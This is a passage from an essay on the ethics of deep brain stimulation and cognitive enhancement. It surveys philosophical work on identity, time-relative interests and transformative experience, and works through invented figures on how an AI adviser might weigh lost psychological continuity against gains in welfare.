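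More recent work addresses how to respond to the changes. Meier and D'Sa's 2025 proposal cites a 2024 study that found altered risk aversion in Parkinson's patients with stimulators. Hurley (2024), in *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, studied what caregivers notice, because researchers have mostly asked patients. Hurley also designed an exercise in which patient and caregiver describe, before the operation, how they see the patient's personality and identity. They can return to these descriptions if the caregiver later thinks something has changed.

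### What DBS is supposed to threaten

Philosophers who read the same interviews disagree about what the patients stand to lose. Schechtman thinks that a sudden, mechanical change can threaten a patient's narrative identity, but that patients may be able to repair their story by remembering that they chose the operation and why.

In *I Am Who I Am*, Baylis (2011) denies that DBS threatens identity. Baylis argues that the claim is false if it means that DBS damages a fixed self, because identities are always developing. It is also misdirected, because other people's discriminatory attitudes to disability harm a patient's identity more than electrodes do. If any dramatic event in someone's story counts as a threat, the claim is true but trivial, because it also covers divorce and bereavement.

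De Haan and colleagues have a good answer to the charge of triviality. Unlike a bereavement, deep brain stimulation has settings, so a technician may be able to remove a change that is a side effect. A patient who has worked that change into her life story might never ask for this. De Haan and colleagues make the same point against Schechtman, arguing that sometimes the device needs adjusting rather than the patient's account of herself.

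Baylis does accept that DBS can threaten agency, for instance when it leads to pathological gambling. Goddard builds on this in *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the “Lens of Agency”*, arguing that the main question is whether stimulation helps or hinders the skills people develop with others and use to govern their own lives. If stimulation damages those skills badly enough, it threatens identity too.

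This works well for the gambler and for the Dutch patient. It works less well for Adrian, who runs his own life better than he has since childhood but whose wife thinks he is somebody else. Goddard gives other people a part in shaping a person's story, so she can say that the wife's view matters, but it is unclear how much. Pugh worries that giving relatives much authority would let them decide which of the patient's values count as authentic, and that they would tend to pick the ones they approve of.

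Pugh's own remedy is to stop treating six ideas as one. Applied to Ruth, they ask different things:

| Idea | Question about Ruth |
|---|---|
| Personality | Have her usual ways of feeling and behaving changed? |
| Identity | Is she the same individual, and does the change fit her life story? |
| Self | Has anything about her changed, including her body and habits? (Theories differ on how much to include.) |
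| Agency | Can she do what she sets out to do? |
| Authenticity | Does the change express who she is, or who she has chosen to become? |
| Autonomy | Does she understand her choices and make them from her own values, without outside control? |

Deep brain stimulation can restore one feature of a person while removing another. It gave the Dutch patient back much of his agency, meaning his ability to act, but took away his autonomy. An AI that reported a single score for "identity preserved" would hide the trade-off he had to decide on.

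Pugh also distinguishes changes in behaviour from changes in the values by which people judge it. He cites an elderly man who developed aggressive hypersexuality under stimulation and afterwards admitted that he couldn't control urges he didn't want. His values were intact, so he could still decide whether the treatment was worth it. If stimulation had made him stop caring how he treated people, his opinion of the treatment would have been much less informative. An AI should therefore look harder for changes in values, even though de Haan and colleagues found few.

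### Who decides how happy the patient should be?

The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and the neurologist Matthis Synofzik have argued that what matters ethically is whether the patient finds a personality change from DBS good or bad, and that it matters little whether DBS changes personality at all. In 2012, they and the bioethicist Joseph Fins discussed a case that tests this view. A patient who had received DBS for OCD asked his doctors for a stronger current than his symptoms required, because it made him happier, and the doctors declined.

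He had a reasonable case. Nobody had established a correct level of happiness for him. The doctors stopped at relief of symptoms, which reflects the purpose of medicine more than any fact about how good a life should feel. If an AI may offer Daniel steadier moods when he isn't ill, it needs to explain why this man may not have a better mood.

One explanation is that more current can bring on mania or hypomania, its milder form, and people in that state have difficulty recognizing it. De Haan and colleagues compare this with being drunk. They also warn against dismissing patients' experience by calling it a symptom, and note that some patients later reject a manic high as "unrealistically good". Another difficulty is that the request was made while the brain was already being stimulated. This objection is weaker because it would equally discredit a request to turn the current down.

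Patients also have less control over DBS than over pills. Leentjens and colleagues point out that anyone can stop taking a drug at once, whereas DBS patients depend largely on a doctor to adjust their settings. This gives the doctor, or an AI in the doctor's place, a duty to explain a refusal to change them.

The sensible time to discuss Ruth's upper limit is before surgery, when she can say how cheerful she would like to be and what she wouldn't give up for it. If she later asks for more, her doctors could lower the current to a setting that still controls her depression, ask her again, and find out how she is sleeping, spending and getting on with her sister. If she still wants it and nothing has gone wrong, the argument for refusing is weak. The AI shouldn't decide by maximising her mood ratings, because it could raise them just by raising the current.

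### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Conventional DBS delivers a steady current until someone changes it. Adaptive (closed-loop) stimulators adjust the current themselves, often using machine learning to recognise patterns that precede symptoms. In early 2025, European and then American regulators cleared Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease, a movement disorder. That clearance does not cover devices that regulate mood.

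Adaptive devices might reduce unwanted changes, since they deliver a strong current only when symptoms require it. But Hurley describes a worry that patients won't know when the device has acted and may wonder whether it is controlling their brain. In a 2020 study that Hurley cites, over half the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. The caregivers in Hurley's own study were describing people with adaptive devices, but the interviewers asked about DBS in general, so the caregivers' answers can't show whether automatic adjustment makes matters better or worse.

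The risk depends on what the controller tracks, and a signal of low mood raises more concern than one linked to stiffness. If Ruth's device tracked low mood, it might respond to her grief at a funeral as it would to a relapse. It would also undermine Meier and D'Sa's comparison of on and off, because "on" would no longer be one state. Ruth might sign a contract at noon under a different current from the one she had at breakfast. At the very least, the device should keep a record of its adjustments that she and her doctors can read, and she should be able to hold it at a fixed setting while she makes an important decision.

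### Telling a side effect from a recovery

Personality questionnaires and symptom scales alone will miss a good deal. Pugh describes a study of 27 Parkinson's patients in which interviews revealed important changes that several personality scales had failed to detect. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that patients report changes, such as feeling stronger or acting without reflection, that a count of symptoms doesn't capture.

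Patients can miss changes too. In a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease, relatives reported three months after surgery that the patients had become less thoughtful and more impulsive, but the patients themselves didn't report these changes. But relatives and friends aren't neutral, and some of Janet's friends preferred her when she didn't answer back.

So Ruth's assessment should begin before the operation and use several observers. Ruth, her sister and an old friend could separately describe what Ruth is like now and what she was like before the depression, so that they don't simply agree with one another. Someone outside the treating team should conduct the interviews, because the surgeons, and an AI that recommended the implant, have an interest in hearing that it went well. The same people should answer again a few weeks, three months and about two years after the operation, since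 Schüpbach and colleagues found problems that late. The questions should cover what she does, what she values and whether she regards the changes as her own.

That would establish that something had changed. Finding out why is harder, because there are at least five candidates:

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Side effect of stimulation | The trait changes with the settings while relief from symptoms stays about the same |
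| Recovery | The trait appears as symptoms lift, and people remember it from before the illness |
| The disease itself | The trait gets worse while settings and drugs stay constant |
| Medication | The trait follows a change of dose |
| Adjusting to being well | The trait develops over months, as roles at home and work shift |

The last of these is called the "burden of normality". Baertschi, Flores Alves Dos Santos and colleagues investigated it in *The burden of normality as a model of psychosocial adjustment* as an explanation of why Parkinson's patients can struggle after successful surgery. A wife who has nursed her husband for ten years may not know what to do when he no longer needs her care, and adjusting the stimulator's voltage will not help with that.

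Medication can distort the baseline for judging how stimulation changes a patient. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports that in the EARLYSTIM trial, which compared stimulation plus drugs with drugs alone, stimulation reduced the behavioural side effects of the medication. Drugs may therefore have already altered a patient by the month before surgery.

Switching the device off won't identify its side effects, because a recovery that depends on the current will disappear too. If Ruth's new sociability vanished along with her good mood, that would show that both depended on the stimulator, but not whether the sociability was an intrusion or simply Ruth without depression. A better test keeps the benefit and varies something else. Parkinson Vereniging's *Proefpersoneninformatie voor deelname aan medisch-wetenschappelijk onderzoek* describes a Dutch trial that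 does this for apathy after DBS. Each patient receives stimulation in the upper and the lower part of the subthalamic nucleus at different times, and neither patient nor researcher knows which is in use.

Before the woman in de Haan and colleagues' study developed a short temper, her sex drive had risen so much that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her. Her therapist found a different setting, and she said "now it's me again". No setting gave Adrian or the Dutch patient what they wanted without the changes that came with it. Ruth's team should look for a setting that improves her mood without making her impatient before asking her to accept impatience as part of getting better. If they can't find one, she will have to decide how much of her old patience she would give up for a better mood.

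## Weighing lost continuity against gained welfare

Ruth can decide for herself how much patience she would give up for a better mood. But an AI that chooses which interventions to recommend must also compare lost continuity with gained welfare, often before the person has said anything about the trade-off. It could use at least four rules, which give different results in Daniel's case.

### Four rules and one set of figures

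The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the AI looks twenty years ahead. Daniel will have 5 units of welfare a year if he stays as he is, or 100 in total, and 8 a year with the enhancement, or 160 in total. Let "connection" measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly Daniel today is psychologically connected, on average, to Daniel over those twenty years. It is 0.9 if he refuses, since people change anyway, and 0.5 if he accepts.

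| Rule | What the AI does | Result for Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | Compares total welfare, provided he survives | 160 beats 100, so it recommends the enhancement |
| Proportional discount | Multiplies welfare by connection | 80 loses to 90, so it advises against |
| Threshold | Counts gains in full above a minimum connection and ignores them below it | It depends on the minimum: he passes at 0.4 and fails at 0.6 |
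| Waivable constraint | Leaves connection largely intact unless he agrees to lose it | He decides |

Under the proportional discount, the enhancement breaks even at a connection of 0.5625, which is 90 divided by 160.

The problem with ignoring how connected Daniel is to the man he would become is that the AI would recommend replacing everything he loves whenever the new life scored 101 for welfare instead of 100. Ignoring connection does make sense if identity is all that matters, because the later man would still be Daniel and his welfare would be Daniel's, however little he had in common with Daniel now.

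A threshold prevents this, but it lets a tiny difference in connection decide whether a gain counts at all. If the minimum is 0.5, all 160 units of Daniel's enhancement count, while an enhancement with a connection of 0.49 would count for nothing, even if it made each year worth 50. A threshold is easier to defend as a test of whether the person survives than as a way of weighing gains.

The constraint settles who decides, but Daniel might still want advice about what to decide. It is also unclear how much of the constraint he can waive. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* applies Parfit's degrees of connection to paternalism. If Daniel is only weakly connected to the man he will become, harming that man is more like harming somebody else, and Daniel's consent does less to excuse it. This would matter if the enhancement caused pain ten years later, but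 it matters much less for the loss of continuity, because that is a loss to Daniel as he is now.

### McMahan's time-relative interests

McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, gives the fullest version of the discount. He thinks it is rational to care about your own future because of relations that come in degrees: psychological connections, psychological continuity, and continuity of the capacity for consciousness. Like Parfit, he doesn't think identity justifies this concern. Your present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and how strongly those relations will hold between you now and you then.

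McMahan doesn't give a formula, so multiplying welfare by connection is a simplification. He also counts a psychological connection only if both mental states belong to the same working brain tissue. Daniel would therefore have no self-interested reason to care about the future of a perfect replica of himself.

The main evidence for the account is how people think about death. If how bad a death is depended only on the amount of good life lost, the worst time to die would be just after beginning to exist, and a 28-week-old fetus's death would be a greater misfortune than a teenager's. McMahan finds this hard to believe. On his account, the fetus loses many good years but has almost no psychological connection to the person who would have lived them, so its interest in them is weak. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) explains that an early embryo has no such interest, while a newborn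 has a slight one.

The philosopher John Broome objects that, on one reading, this account ranks lives in a circle. If each life is written as a list of its welfare in successive periods, (1, −1, 4) is better than (1, 1, 1), which is better than (1), a life that ends after one period. But someone entering the second period with little connection to the third may care more about avoiding the −1 than about reaching the 4, which seems to make (1) better than (1, −1, 4). McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, replies that the last comparison concerns a person's interest at one time, while the others concern the goodness of whole lives.

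An AI can therefore tell Daniel, without contradicting itself, that the enhanced life would be better as a whole and that he now has slightly less self-interested reason to want it.

### Five small steps

Suppose the AI splits the enhancement into five quick steps, each of which raises yearly welfare by 0.6 and keeps 0.85 of the connection. Before each step, Daniel compares taking it with stopping, judging from his position at that point and using 0.9 for the connection if he stops.

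| Step | Score if he stops | Score if he takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| 2 | 100.8 | 105.4 |
| 3 | 111.6 | 115.6 |
| 4 | 122.4 | 125.8 |
| 5 | 133.2 | 136.0 |

Every step passes. But if connection multiplies across steps, the connection between Daniel at the start and Daniel at the end is only 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, and the whole series scores about 71. That is well below the 90 he would get by refusing, and below even the 80 for the single large enhancement, which the AI had already advised against.

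This result depends partly on how the AI counts ordinary change. The 0.9 for stopping reflects how much Daniel would drift over twenty years anyway. If each step's 0.85 already includes that drift, multiplying the five together counts it five times. Counting it once gives a connection of about 0.68, and the series scores about 108, which beats 90. If 0.85 is the effect of the step alone, the AI must add the drift, and the first step then scores about 86 and fails. As long as connection multiplies across steps and the AI treats drift consistently, a series passes whenever every step does.

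That doesn't make small steps safe, because the connection left after several steps may not be the product of the connection kept at each step. Suppose the five steps replace 10, 9, 8, 8 and 7 per cent of Daniel's traits, and replace only traits he had at the start. Each step still passes, though narrowly. But he ends up with 58 per cent of his original traits, and 8 × 0.58 is about 4.6 a year, less than the 5 he began with. Drift doesn't affect this comparison, since it lowers both figures in the same proportion. This pattern is quite likely, because an AI improving Daniel in steps would mostly work on traits it hadn't improved yet.

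*Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed, 2018) describes a related problem. In its example, Alice expects 60 units of welfare on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday, leaving 40 and 90. By Tuesday she cares much more about Wednesday because it is close, so she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 units on each day, 10 fewer than if she had made no trades.

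Alice loses because her discount for one day's delay changes as the day approaches. Ahmed argues that a discount based on connection will change this way whenever some links fade faster than others, as memories of breakfast presumably fade faster than character traits. She could avoid the loss if she became more patient at just the right rate, but he sees no reason why rationality should require that. If Monday's decision had bound her, she would have kept her 40 and 90.

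### Should the original Daniel's verdict bind?

Alice's losses are one reason to let the earliest verdict stand. Another comes from McMahan's idea of a dependent interest, one that will exist only if someone does what they are considering doing. The interests peculiar to Daniel after step three are dependent because he will have them only if the AI takes him that far, whereas the original Daniel has his interests whatever the AI does. If the AI let the later Daniels' verdicts outweigh the original's, it would be relying on verdicts that its own interventions had produced.

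John Danaher, in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), doubts that any one period of a life should have authority over another, except in cases such as illness that takes away the ability to decide. He is responding to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks adults, unlike children, have the capacities needed to make final plans for their lives. On Agar's view, a child's plans should answer to the adult she will become, and an adult who expects radical enhancement is in the same position as the child. If each enhanced self wants a further enhancement, nobody reaches the stage at which their plans are final. Danaher replies that Agar has nearly defined adulthood as the stage after which nobody should change their values, which assumes much of what Agar needs to prove.

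Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, argues that adults who don't expect radical enhancement can reject the judgment of an enhanced self who would find their love of Jane Austen worthless. He doesn't think making the change gradual affects this, since dementia usually comes on gradually and people still have every reason to prevent it.

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, is more hopeful about small steps, and defends repeated moderate enhancements as a path to radical enhancement. But the effects on each person must be moderate compared with that person's own baseline, measured from the age of two onwards. The radical change would build up over generations, with some enhancements given before birth or in infancy. So an adult like Daniel couldn't take all five steps if together they amounted to a radical change.

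A reasonable compromise is for the original verdict to constrain the AI's planning but not Daniel. If the AI already intends all five steps, they are one intervention, and it should score the whole series from the start and show him the result before step one. If he comes back three years later, unprompted, and asks for another step, the AI should remind him of the old score, but he can set it aside, as people do with plans they made at twenty.

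### Growing up and recovering

The comparison with growing up also counts against discounting welfare gains for lost continuity. An AI that measured the discount from who a four-year-old is now would give little weight to her welfare as an adult, and might conclude that sending her to school wasn't worthwhile.

McMahan faces a harder version of this problem. Suppose a pregnant woman refuses folic acid and takes daily saunas, and her child is born with spina bifida but could have been born without it. The fetus has almost no interest in its adult life, so the injury hardly goes against its interests at the time. McMahan once answered that the injury frustrates the interests the child will have later. He now thinks this answer often fails, because the child may grow up to have a partner, children and a vocation that she would never have had without the condition. The child could then rationally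 be glad of her actual life, even though a life without the condition would have been better. McMahan still thinks the mother clearly acted wrongly, but he has to explain this by comparing her act with causing a less well-off person to exist instead of a better-off one.

A small child has only a weak psychological connection to the adult they will become, so their present interests can fail to protect them from being changed. The adult may then have no grounds for complaint, because they will have formed attachments within the life that resulted. An AI that considered only time-relative interests could therefore do almost anything to a small child and expect the resulting adult to be satisfied. For children, it should give full weight to how well the whole life would go.

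The discount for lost connection is less likely to count against recovery when the illness is severe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ruth's life would be worth 2 a year without the implant and 6 with it. Over twenty years, refusing scores 36 (40 × 0.9, her connection if she refuses). If her connection after the implant is 0.5, accepting scores 60 (120 × 0.5). Accepting would score higher than refusing at any connection above 0.3. But the discount can rule out a treatment with a modest benefit. If a patient's welfare would rise only from 4 to 5 a year and connection after treatment would be 0.7, refusing scores 72 (80 × 0.9) and accepting scores 70 (100 × 0.7).

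The choice of baseline also matters. The figure of 0.5 compares Ruth after the implant with Ruth as she is now. Ruth after recovery might be more connected to Ruth before the depression than Ruth is now. Someone like Adrian, who fell ill at 13, has no such baseline.

The discount also mishandles suffering. If a patient is in such pain that each year is worth −1, twenty years are worth −20. An intervention that left the pain unchanged but cut connection to 0.5 would raise the score to −10, so the AI would recommend erasing the patient's memories and character.

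McMahan gives a good reason to reject this. If you knew that someone would erase your entire psychology while your brain stayed conscious, and then torture your body, it would still be rational to fear the torture, even though no psychological connection would remain. He thinks continuity of consciousness alone can justify concern about extreme suffering in the near future, but justifies much less concern, if any, about future benefits. He also suggests that time-relative interests matter less morally when suffering is at stake than when benefits are. An AI should therefore not discount a patient's serious future suffering, however much the patient will have changed by then.

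### Very long lives

Glannon's objection to very long lives also depends on our connection to our future selves weakening over time. In *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* (2002), he argues that we would then have less reason to care about those selves. He worries too that longer lives might lower the quality of life for everyone.

A proportional discount doesn't support Glannon's conclusion. Suppose every year is worth 5 units and connection to the present falls by 1 per cent a year. The next 80 years are worth about 276 units now, and the next 200 are worth about 433. The later years add less, but still add something. To make them worthless, Glannon needs a threshold. According to *What sort of person could have a radically extended lifespan?* (2018), he has one, because he thinks a person literally can't survive too large an increase in lifespan. The people at the two ends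 of that life would, on his view, be too psychologically dissimilar.

Bostrom compares this with a child growing up, but he also disputes that a very long life would weaken a person's links to their earlier self. He says he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years, and he notes that old people often remember early adulthood quite well. Better memory would remove the worry about forgetting. Even if the links did eventually weaken, he thinks it more plausible that surviving and developing can be desirable than that one should prefer to die.

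Some evidence supports Glannon on how people feel about such a future. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* reports that people felt more separate from their future selves when they imagined the extremely distant future, even without biological ageing. But feeling distant from the person you might be in 150 years is a poor reason to refuse the next ten years. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, says he would be happy to sample a few million years and see how it goes. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, even treats fading memory as an advantage because it helps answer the objection that a very long life would become boring.

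### Nobody knows how to measure connection

Daniel's result depends on the difference between 0.5 and 0.5625, and no instrument can measure connection that finely. Researchers can ask people how connected they feel to their future selves, and the answers predict some of their choices. In *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice*, people who rated two parts of their lives as more closely connected discounted money and good days at work less over that interval. But this doesn't show that a rating of 0.5 means half of someone's psychology will survive.

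The AI would also have to decide how much weight to give each psychological link. Max More argues in *The Diachronic Self* (2014) that values contribute a great deal to connectedness and memories of particular events contribute little. An enhancement that kept all Daniel's memories but changed what he cared about would therefore preserve much less connectedness by More's account than by a measure based on memory alone.

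The discount is still useful when the answer doesn't depend on a precise figure. If the AI can only estimate that connection would be between 0.35 and 0.65, Ruth's implant scores at least 42, against 36 for refusing, so it passes across the whole range. Daniel's enhancement scores between 56 and 104, against 90 for refusing, so the AI should tell him it can't settle the question.

### Improvement and decline

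Max More thinks the discount should apply equally whether Daniel becomes cleverer or duller, though this may seem unfair. He compares someone who becomes stronger, smarter and emotionally better balanced with someone who declines in all three respects. If the changes are equally large, he argues, the loss of connection is equal too, because connection depends on how much changed and not on whether anyone likes the change. An abrupt enough improvement could even end a person's existence, just as a massive stroke could.

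He accepts that improvements usually reduce connection less than decline does in practice, since they tend to keep an old ability and add to it, while decline destroys something. He also measures connection by how many of the earlier person's characteristics the later person keeps, not by how many of the later person's characteristics the earlier person had. Learning a new language would therefore not reduce Daniel's connection to his later self unless it displaced something else.

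This is the right way to measure connection, because the discount already distinguishes improvement from decline through welfare. Survey respondents do tend to see a change for the worse as a bigger break in identity. But if an injury reduced Daniel's welfare to 2 a year with the same connection of 0.5, his future would already score only 20, compared with 80 for the enhancement.

But one can accept this measure without accepting the proportional rule, and Max More himself thinks our concern for our future can rationally exceed our degree of connection to it. He says most people would rather develop and gradually lose some connection than stay exactly as they are. If the AI used the square root of connection, for example, the enhancement would score about 113 and refusing it about 95, so the AI would recommend the enhancement.

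The philosopher Raymond Martin goes further. He imagines a safe, painless operation that turns you into the person you most want to be, but erases more of your memories the more it changes you. He thinks most people would choose it even if it cost them their identity. Max More agrees that many would, but doubts that they would lose their identity, because their ideal selves would share their present values. That argument is less reassuring for Daniel, whose values may change.

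Connection also poorly represents a change of values that Daniel would hate. McMahan discusses a man who is an atheist at 30, converts to Christianity at 90 and will be an atheist again at 95. At 90, the prospect disturbs him because the future atheist will be strongly related to *him*. If the future atheist were practically a stranger, the man would have less reason to mind. If Daniel dreads becoming contemptuous of slower people, a low connection score would likewise imply that he should dread it less. The AI should report such a change separately instead of including it in the score.

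### Treatment and enhancement

For a treatment that relieves serious suffering, the AI should not apply a discount. It should check that the patient would survive, compare how well their life would go with and without the treatment, and then ask permission. For an enhancement, it should calculate the proportional discount from the start, use it as a warning, and leave the decision to a person who can waive the loss.

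This difference is justified because suffering matters even when connection is weak, and because someone with a poor life has less to lose. A medical label can't justify it, since a mild illness in someone with a good life is closer to Daniel's case than to Ruth's, and an enhancement that ended years of misery would be closer to Ruth's. In Ruth's case, the discount wouldn't change the recommendation, and applying it would require a measurement that nobody can make reliably.

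In favour of enhancement, Brennan points out that Parkinson's patients may not expect stimulation to change their personality, whereas someone seeking a neurological enhancement wants psychological change and can prepare for it. Daniel's waiver might therefore be better informed than Ruth's, at least about the fact that he will change. This is a reason to prepare Ruth more carefully, but it does not make her relief count for less.

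The comparison also changes if Daniel, like Jake Sullivan, would otherwise die. If refusing meant dying at once, it would score 0, and the enhancement would score higher even with a connection of 0.1. Agar thinks radical enhancement would be imprudent for most people, but he accepts that it can be reasonable to risk death to avoid a greater risk of it, as when someone jumps from an out-of-control car heading for a cliff.

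## Advising someone who cannot know what the change will be like

Leaving the decision to Daniel assumes that he can make it well. He would have to judge a way of thinking and feeling that he has never had, and by the time he knew what it was like, he would judge it by different values. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the ordinary method of rational choice fails in such cases. If she is right, an AI can't solve the problem just by giving him better predictions.

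### The vampire's offer

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You must answer at midnight, and you can't change your mind later. Vampires you have met say the choice is easy. One of them, an old friend who used to find drinking blood disgusting, tells you that only a vampire can understand what the life is worth, but that he knows you well and is sure you will be happy.

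The usual way to decide has four steps, which Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out in a review of the debate:

1. Judge how good each possible outcome of an option would be.
2. Judge how probable each outcome is.
3. Multiply each value by its probability and add up the results.
4. Do the same for every other option, and choose the one with the highest total.

Someone considering Dracula's offer can't take the first step, which is to assign a value to each outcome. Part of an outcome's value is what it would be like to live through it, which Paul calls its subjective value. She thinks people judge this by imagining the outcome, and that they can't imagine a kind of experience they have never had, just as someone who has never seen colour can't learn from a description what light blue looks like. Becoming a vampire is therefore "epistemically transformative", meaning that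 you can learn what it is like only by becoming one.

Becoming a vampire is also "personally transformative", because it changes what you care about most. You find drinking blood revolting now, but you would find it delightful as a vampire. Even a perfect description of the life would not solve this problem, because the four steps need one set of values and your choice determines which set you will have.

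Daniel's enhancement would probably change him in both ways. Ruth's implant is a less clear case, because she has been well before but has never been impulsive. While depressed, she may also find it hard to imagine enjoying anything, so her old letters might be a better guide than her imagination.

According to Villiger, Paul's argument rests on three assumptions: that rational people decide by consulting values that really exist in their minds, that what an outcome feels like matters to the decision, and that people must learn this by imagining the outcome for the choice to be authentically theirs. Critics have attacked all three. Some reply that standard decision theory needs only a person's present preferences, so a transformative choice is just a very uncertain one. Others think that facts about achievement or duty can be enough reason to choose. Daniel might accept because he wants to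 prove theorems that are beyond him now, whatever that feels like. Villiger sides with Paul on this point because an unknown experience could be bad enough to outweigh any such reason.

The assumption about imagination has drawn the most criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could work up gradually from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Paul answers that if you learned enough from earlier experience, the later experience isn't transformative for you. This saves her definition, but her argument then covers fewer real choices than it first seemed to. Daniel may have learned something about a mild enhancement from days when he thought unusually clearly, but very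 little about an enormous one.

### Choosing in order to find out

In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul proposes that you can rationally accept Dracula's offer because you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. Someone can have a child for this reason without claiming to know that it will make her happier. Refusing can be just as rational, because a person may prefer to keep her present life and values even if the experts are right that she would be happier with a child.

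This gives Daniel a reason he can understand now, but Villiger reports that the proposal found little support. If an unknown experience can outweigh every other value, it should be able to outweigh the value of discovery too. It is also unclear what sort of value discovery has. If the value lies in how the new experience feels, Daniel can't assess it beforehand. If it lies in having had a wider range of experiences, it is another of the values that Paul thought could not settle the choice.

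Her proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, which is a serious drawback when an AI could design many different enhancements. Daniel would discover as much by becoming ruthless as by becoming generous. An AI shouldn't treat "I'd like to find out" as consent to whichever change it favours.

### Asking people who have done it

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks you should trust the vampires more than L. A. Paul thinks you should. In his *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), a vampire tells him that if you can't imagine an experience, you have all the more reason to rely on people who have had it.

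Suppose Sally wants a happy life and is deciding whether to have a child. Paul objects that studies of parents give Sally evidence about other people, not about her. The vampire replies that Sally would be foolish to refuse antibiotics just because researchers had tested them on other people. Sally's own forecast isn't much of an alternative, because people are bad at predicting what will make them happy and overrate things like big houses and fancy cars.

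An adviser can also narrow the data. Bloom cites research in which parents were happier than childless couples in Norway and Hungary but less happy in Australia, Britain and the United States. Other studies found that parents reported more meaning in their lives, even when they were no happier. An AI could look for people who resembled Sally and report on their happiness or their sense of meaning, whichever she cared about.

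The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that you know your own chances only if you know you aren't an exception. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's invented example, half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her chance is one in two. An AI with detailed records could correct for the epidural, but not for a difference that nobody recorded.

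The best evidence in Bloom's dialogue comes from a study by the economist Steven Levitt. People who were undecided about something important, such as quitting a job or leaving a partner, visited a website and flipped a virtual coin, where heads meant making the change. They flipped it more than 20,000 times over a year. People who got heads were more likely to make the change, and they later reported being happier than people who got tails. Because the coin was random, this can't be explained by happier people being bolder. The result suggests that people who are torn about a big change are too cautious. It is weaker evidence about Daniel, because he likes his life and few of the changes can have altered anyone's values as much as his enhancement might.

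Villiger also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against Paul's view that such experiences are uniquely hard to foresee.

### When the change produces the satisfaction

Paul grants that research can predict how people will respond. She asks us to suppose that everyone who has a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards. You could then be sure that you would be content too, but that wouldn't be a good reason to have one. Similarly, the vampires' reports show that vampires like being vampires, which isn't a good reason for you, as a human, to become one.

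The problem posed by Bloom's vampire case has a partial answer. Suppose a course in jazz appreciation would make you love jazz. It would be silly to refuse the course because you don't like jazz now, so a new preference isn't suspect merely because the change produced it. Bloom accepts this, except for moral values. If you think it is wrong to treat people as food, you have good reason not to become someone who thinks it is fine.

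After the jazz course, you can still tell a good record from a bad one, and you would complain about the bad one. The lobotomy in Paul's example leaves people content with whatever happens to them. To check for this difference, the AI should predict how Daniel would rate an enhanced life that went well and one that went badly. If he would be delighted with both, his satisfaction would be poor evidence that the life was good.

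Even if the AI could predict without error that Daniel would rate his enhanced life 9 out of 10, it would know only that he would be content, not whether he has reason to become the man who gives that rating. A similar prediction about Ruth would leave less unresolved, because her current values already lead her to want relief.

Knowing which options a person would later approve of may also not be enough to choose between them. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that people facing a transformative choice might be happy whichever way they decided. They might also regret either choice. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the book poor and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and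 wish she had. An AI that tried to spare her regret could recommend neither option. Daniel could have a similar problem with his textbook if the enhancement made him a harsher judge of it.

### Giving each self a vote

Requiring approval both before and after a change would block cases like that of Chiang, who was grateful for being brainwashed, but Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that it isn't enough. He imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child:

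| | Value of remaining child-free | Value of being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Judged before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Judged after adopting | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so adoption passes both tests. But becoming a parent lowers the value he puts on his life in general, and he ends up rating his life at 12. If he had stayed child-free, he would have kept rating it at 120, with only slight regret.

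To solve this, Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. For each option, every self that would exist scores the resulting life. The person deciding gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and compares the options by their weighted average scores. If the would-be parent gives his present self three quarters of the weight, adopting scores 99 (0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12). Staying child-free scores 120, so he shouldn't adopt.

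For Daniel, suppose that staying as he is scores 10 by his present values, which he would keep. Changing scores 2 by his present values and 12 by the new ones. If *w* is the weight given to his present self, changing scores 2*w* + 12(1 − *w*), or 12 − 10*w*. Changing therefore scores higher than staying only if *w* is below 0.2.

| Weight of the present self | Score for staying | Score for changing |
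|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 4.5 |

The change would be the better option only if Daniel gave his future self more than four fifths of the weight. The AI can tell him this without telling him what weight to choose.

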